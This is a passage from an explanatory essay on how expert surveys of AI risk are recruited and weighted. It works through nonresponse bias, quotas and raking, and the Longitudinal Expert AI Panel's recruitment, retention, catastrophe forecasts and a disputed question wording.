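The smaller survey has more sampling error than the bigger one but leaves less room for nonresponse bias. Losing 0.6 points of precision to narrow the range by 25 points seems worthwhile. Both surveys have the same coverage error because they use the same list.

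The range shrinks whenever more people answer, but the bias shrinks only if the extra answers come from a less skewed group. Suppose 41% of the researchers on the list would give at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and an ordinary survey gets answers from 21.3% of them and 10.7% of the rest. The published share is then 58%, 17 points too high. If more money and more reminders add 25 points to both response rates, 40% of the list answers and the published share falls to 47%. But if they instead multiply both rates by 2.7, the overall rate is again 40% and the published share is still 58%.

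A 40% response rate is also optimistic. No published ESPAI round has exceeded 21.5%, and Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows reached 41% with only one question. If $100 and persistent emails still brought in only 15%, the smaller survey would cost $60,000 and produce 600 answers, with as much room for nonresponse bias as before and more sampling error. The payments also don't cover staff time, which could be expensive if someone has to write to or phone thousands of people individually.

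### Going back to people who didn't answer

Organisers can instead run an ordinary survey first and then spend the rest of their budget on a random subset of the people who ignored it. Müller and Bostrom tried this with 28 people and got three answers, too few to be useful. Suppose AI Impacts had drawn 400 of its 15,681 nonrespondents, offered them $300 each and persuaded half of them to answer, at a cost of $60,000. If 45% of these 200 people gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the estimate for the whole list would be:

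0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × 45% = 47%

The 200 late answers stand in for 85% of the list, so they largely determine the result. Because there are only 200 of them, the result has a sampling error of about six points either way. The 200 people who refused twice would still be missing. They represent 42.5% of the list, so the range with no assumptions about their answers would be 42.5 points wide, half as wide as before. The organisers also need to know who has already answered.

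This remedy directly addresses nonresponse bias by collecting opinions from people who had declined to give them. Like the smaller sample, it leaves out people who were never on the list.

### Quotas and weights

With quotas, organisers decide in advance how many people they want from each field, sector or region, and keep inviting until they have them. Quotas can reduce coverage error if organisers draw up new lists for groups missing from conference papers, such as economists or company staff who don't publish. They also stop one eager group from crowding out the others. But organisers have to find and invite more people from groups that rarely accept.

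A quota doesn't make the people recruited from each group more typical of that group. If sceptical engineers ignore the invitation, the organisers can fill the engineering quota with worried ones, and the sample will look balanced. Someone also has to choose the proportions, and it isn't obvious how many economists a panel on AI needs for each computer scientist.

Weighting is cheaper, because the organisers do it after the answers are in. People from underrepresented groups count for more and people from overrepresented groups count for less, until the respondents match the list on traits that the organisers know for everyone. Suppose 14% of the people on a list have ties to effective altruism, but 28% of the respondents do. Each respondent with ties gets a weight of 14 ÷ 28 = 0.5, and each of the others gets 86 ÷ 72 = 1.19. If the two groups' mean estimates of a risk are 20% and 5%, then:

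unweighted mean = 0.28 × 20 + 0.72 × 5 = 9.2%

weighted mean = 0.14 × 20 + 0.86 × 5 = 7.1%

The weighted figure is right only if, within each group, the people who answered hold the same views as the people who didn't. Suppose respondents without EA ties average 5% because a worried fifth say 21% and the rest say 1%. If the worried ones were twice as likely as the rest to answer, they make up 11% of everyone on the full list without EA ties, and that group's true mean is 3.2%. The correct overall figure is 0.14 × 20 + 0.86 × 3.2 = 5.6%, so weighting has removed 2.1 points of a 3.6-point error.

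To remove the remaining 1.5 points, the organisers would need to know how many people on the list were worried about extinction, which is what the survey is meant to find out. They can look up researchers' employers and citations, but not their opinions about extinction.

### Recording ties and channels

Asking participants about their ties to communities such as EA can show readers how much the result depends on one community, though it doesn't reduce any error by itself. For this to work, the organisers must publish the forecasts separately for people with and without ties. It takes only a question or two, but in a small sample the breakdown might identify individuals. The XPT's organisers asked about EA meetups, but they had no matching figure for the people who might have joined and didn't, so nobody can say how overrepresented the movement was.

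Reporting results separately for each recruitment channel is just as easy. The organisers record how each person heard of the study, then publish the number invited, the number who answered and the typical forecast for each channel. Readers could break down Müller and Bostrom's 18% by group only because the two had published results for their four groups separately. An open call has no count of people invited, but readers can still compare its participants' answers with everyone else's. The main limits are that groups become small and that some people hear of a study through several channels.

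### How LEAP chose its panel

The Forecasting Research Institute used several of these remedies when it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, three years after the XPT. Panellists answer a set of five or six forecasting questions about every month, for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, say they wanted the prominent experts "whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult". They drew up lists for four groups:

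- computer scientists: highly cited AI authors of different ages, and authors of the top-rated papers at leading conferences
- economists: highly cited authors on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of leading US economists, and people who had attended economics conferences on AI
- industry: contributors to the most advanced models, and staff at AI companies that had raised a lot of money
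- policy: research staff at institutions that lead the debate on AI, from RAND and Brookings to the AI Now Institute

The team also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and 12 of them joined. When too few people accepted, the team extended its own lists.

| Group | Original list | Extended list | Took part | Share of extended list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
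| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

This design fills much of the gap that the ESPAI leaves, since economists, policy researchers and company staff can take part without having published at a machine-learning conference. Balancing the panel took extra work, because the team needed 29 names for each industry participant but only nine for each policy researcher.

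The whole panel had 339 experts, 59 more than the table shows. The extra experts probably came mostly from 172 candidates whom invited experts had recommended. If all 59 did, 34% of the recommended candidates joined, about five times the rate for the lists. They could stay on the panel only if they fit one of the other categories or had more than 1,000 citations (300 for PhD students and other junior researchers), and this rule excluded only seven of those who enrolled. So perhaps a sixth of a carefully designed panel was recruited through experts' networks. Comparing the recommended experts' forecasts with the others' would show whether that matters.

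LEAP invited another 67 people through Good Judgment, a forecasting company that keeps a register of superforecasters, and 60 took part. Its comparisons between superforecasters and experts therefore draw on about 90% of a short list of superforecasters and 7% of a long list of experts. The panel's 1,400 members of the public are probably unusual too, because they came mainly from people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies.

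### Who joined and who stayed

Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-explained reasoning. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, so the base pay was roughly $227 an hour. That is somewhat more than the ESPAI paid, but the commitment is much bigger. Someone who enjoys forecasting and follows AI closely will find the work far more attractive than someone who considers long-range predictions about AI a waste of time.

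Murphy and colleagues could measure part of this selection because they had coded ties to EA for the people they invited as well as for those who took part. The figures were 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents, the proportions in the weighting example above. People with ties were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to take part:

(28 ÷ 72) ÷ (14 ÷ 86) = 2.4

Critics and defenders of the ESPAI have had to guess at ratios like this one. It doesn't carry over directly, because the ESPAI asked for 16 minutes rather than a year and having ties to EA isn't the same as being worried. Murphy and colleagues also deliberately defined such ties broadly, counting anyone who worked on AI safety or whose employer had received EA money. Still, the ratio shows that differences of more than twofold occur in this field, and in the ESPAI a ratio of 1.37 between worried researchers and others would be enough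 to bring the median below 5%.

Employees of the leading AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, so they were about 40% as likely to take part as other invitees. Seniority made less difference, since 56% of invitees and 50% of respondents had more than ten years' experience.

To correct for these gaps, the team used raking, a method common in opinion polls. Raking adjusts respondents' weights to match the list on one trait at a time, cycling through the traits until all of them fit reasonably well at once. The traits were age, experience, gender, continent, education, EA ties and work at a top lab, and the team gave each of the four fields equal weight. Weighting reduced the share of respondents with EA ties from 28% to 12% and raised the share from top labs from 8% to 16%.

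Murphy and colleagues report that weighting barely changed their results. This is good evidence that EA ties did not drive the panel's forecasts in its first three waves, but those waves covered AI progress, science and adoption, not the chance of a catastrophe, where EA ties might matter much more. Weighting also assumes that the few lab employees who joined have similar views to the many who didn't.

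LEAP seems to have kept a larger share of its experts than the XPT, which lost half within four months. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% between the second and third. The 23% figure is hard to reconcile with LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which reports 277 experts in the second wave. Only 339 experts completed any of the first three waves, so the drop to 277 should be at most 18%, unless the 277 include people who left some questions blank.

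264 experts and superforecasters completed both LEAP's first survey and its eighth, which ran in April and May 2026. Even if all 60 superforecasters were among them, at least 60% of the experts (204 of at most 339) were still taking part after nine months. LEAP's lighter workload probably explains some of the improvement in retention over the XPT.

### What the panel has found

LEAP's four groups of experts gave similar forecasts in the first three waves. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists weren't consistently more sceptical than industry staff, for example. How many people LEAP recruited from each field therefore made little difference to its forecasts of AI progress. But the groups could still disagree about danger, as Müller and Bostrom's groups did.

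A panel can also show whether people have changed their minds, which is difficult when each round of a survey recruits different respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers wave 8, which repeated a question about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. On a ten-point scale, electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, closing more than half of the gap between the groups. New recruits can't explain this change because the comparison excluded them, but the people who had left might have changed their answers differently.

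On some questions, the superforecasters had even come to expect faster AI progress than the experts did. Their median year for AI completing software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% reliability, was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' earlier forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less.

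LEAP turned to catastrophe in wave 9, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts' chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| By the end of | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
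| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Without either assumption, the experts' figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). They can't be compared with the ESPAI's 5% because the questions were too different.

The same wave included a question about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters are thus not always less worried than experts, despite what readers of the XPT might assume. For the larger catastrophe, the institute's summary gives only the experts' medians and doesn't split them by field or EA ties. It therefore doesn't show whether the XPT's eightfold gap between the two groups persists with better recruitment, or how much the movement's members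 affect the estimate.

LEAP has an advantage over the XPT because its members joined almost a year before these questions came up, while the XPT's call for experts was about existential risk from the start. Wave 10, in June and July 2026, asked the same panel about benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. A survey about only risks or only benefits might have attracted mainly pessimists or mainly optimists. LEAP's members sign up for the whole series, although they can skip a month.

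### The dispute over the 2030 question

The main objection to LEAP's most criticised result is about wording, but the result also depends on recruitment. Wave 1 described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The report originally said the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the "rapid" scenario. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

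An expert's own probability of rapid progress can differ considerably from the share of panellists they expect to choose "rapid". Suppose, to adapt an example from titotal, that an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expert's best estimate of the vote share is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36%. Some participants probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead of the vote share, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question this way. The published 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions.

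The institute corrected the wording. Ezra Karger defended the format, saying that the organisers can score a forecast of the panel's votes, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Karger also said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepts that the error concerns only one of 18 questions, but considers that question key because few of the others cover AI progress as a whole. titotal suggests asking experts directly for their own probability and adding a separate question that the organisers can score.

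The format also makes the correct answer depend on who is still on the panel in 2030. If sceptics stop answering the monthly surveys sooner than enthusiasts do, the share choosing "rapid" will rise, regardless of what AI can do by then. Wave 8's question about artificial general intelligence has the same weakness. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that such a system exists.
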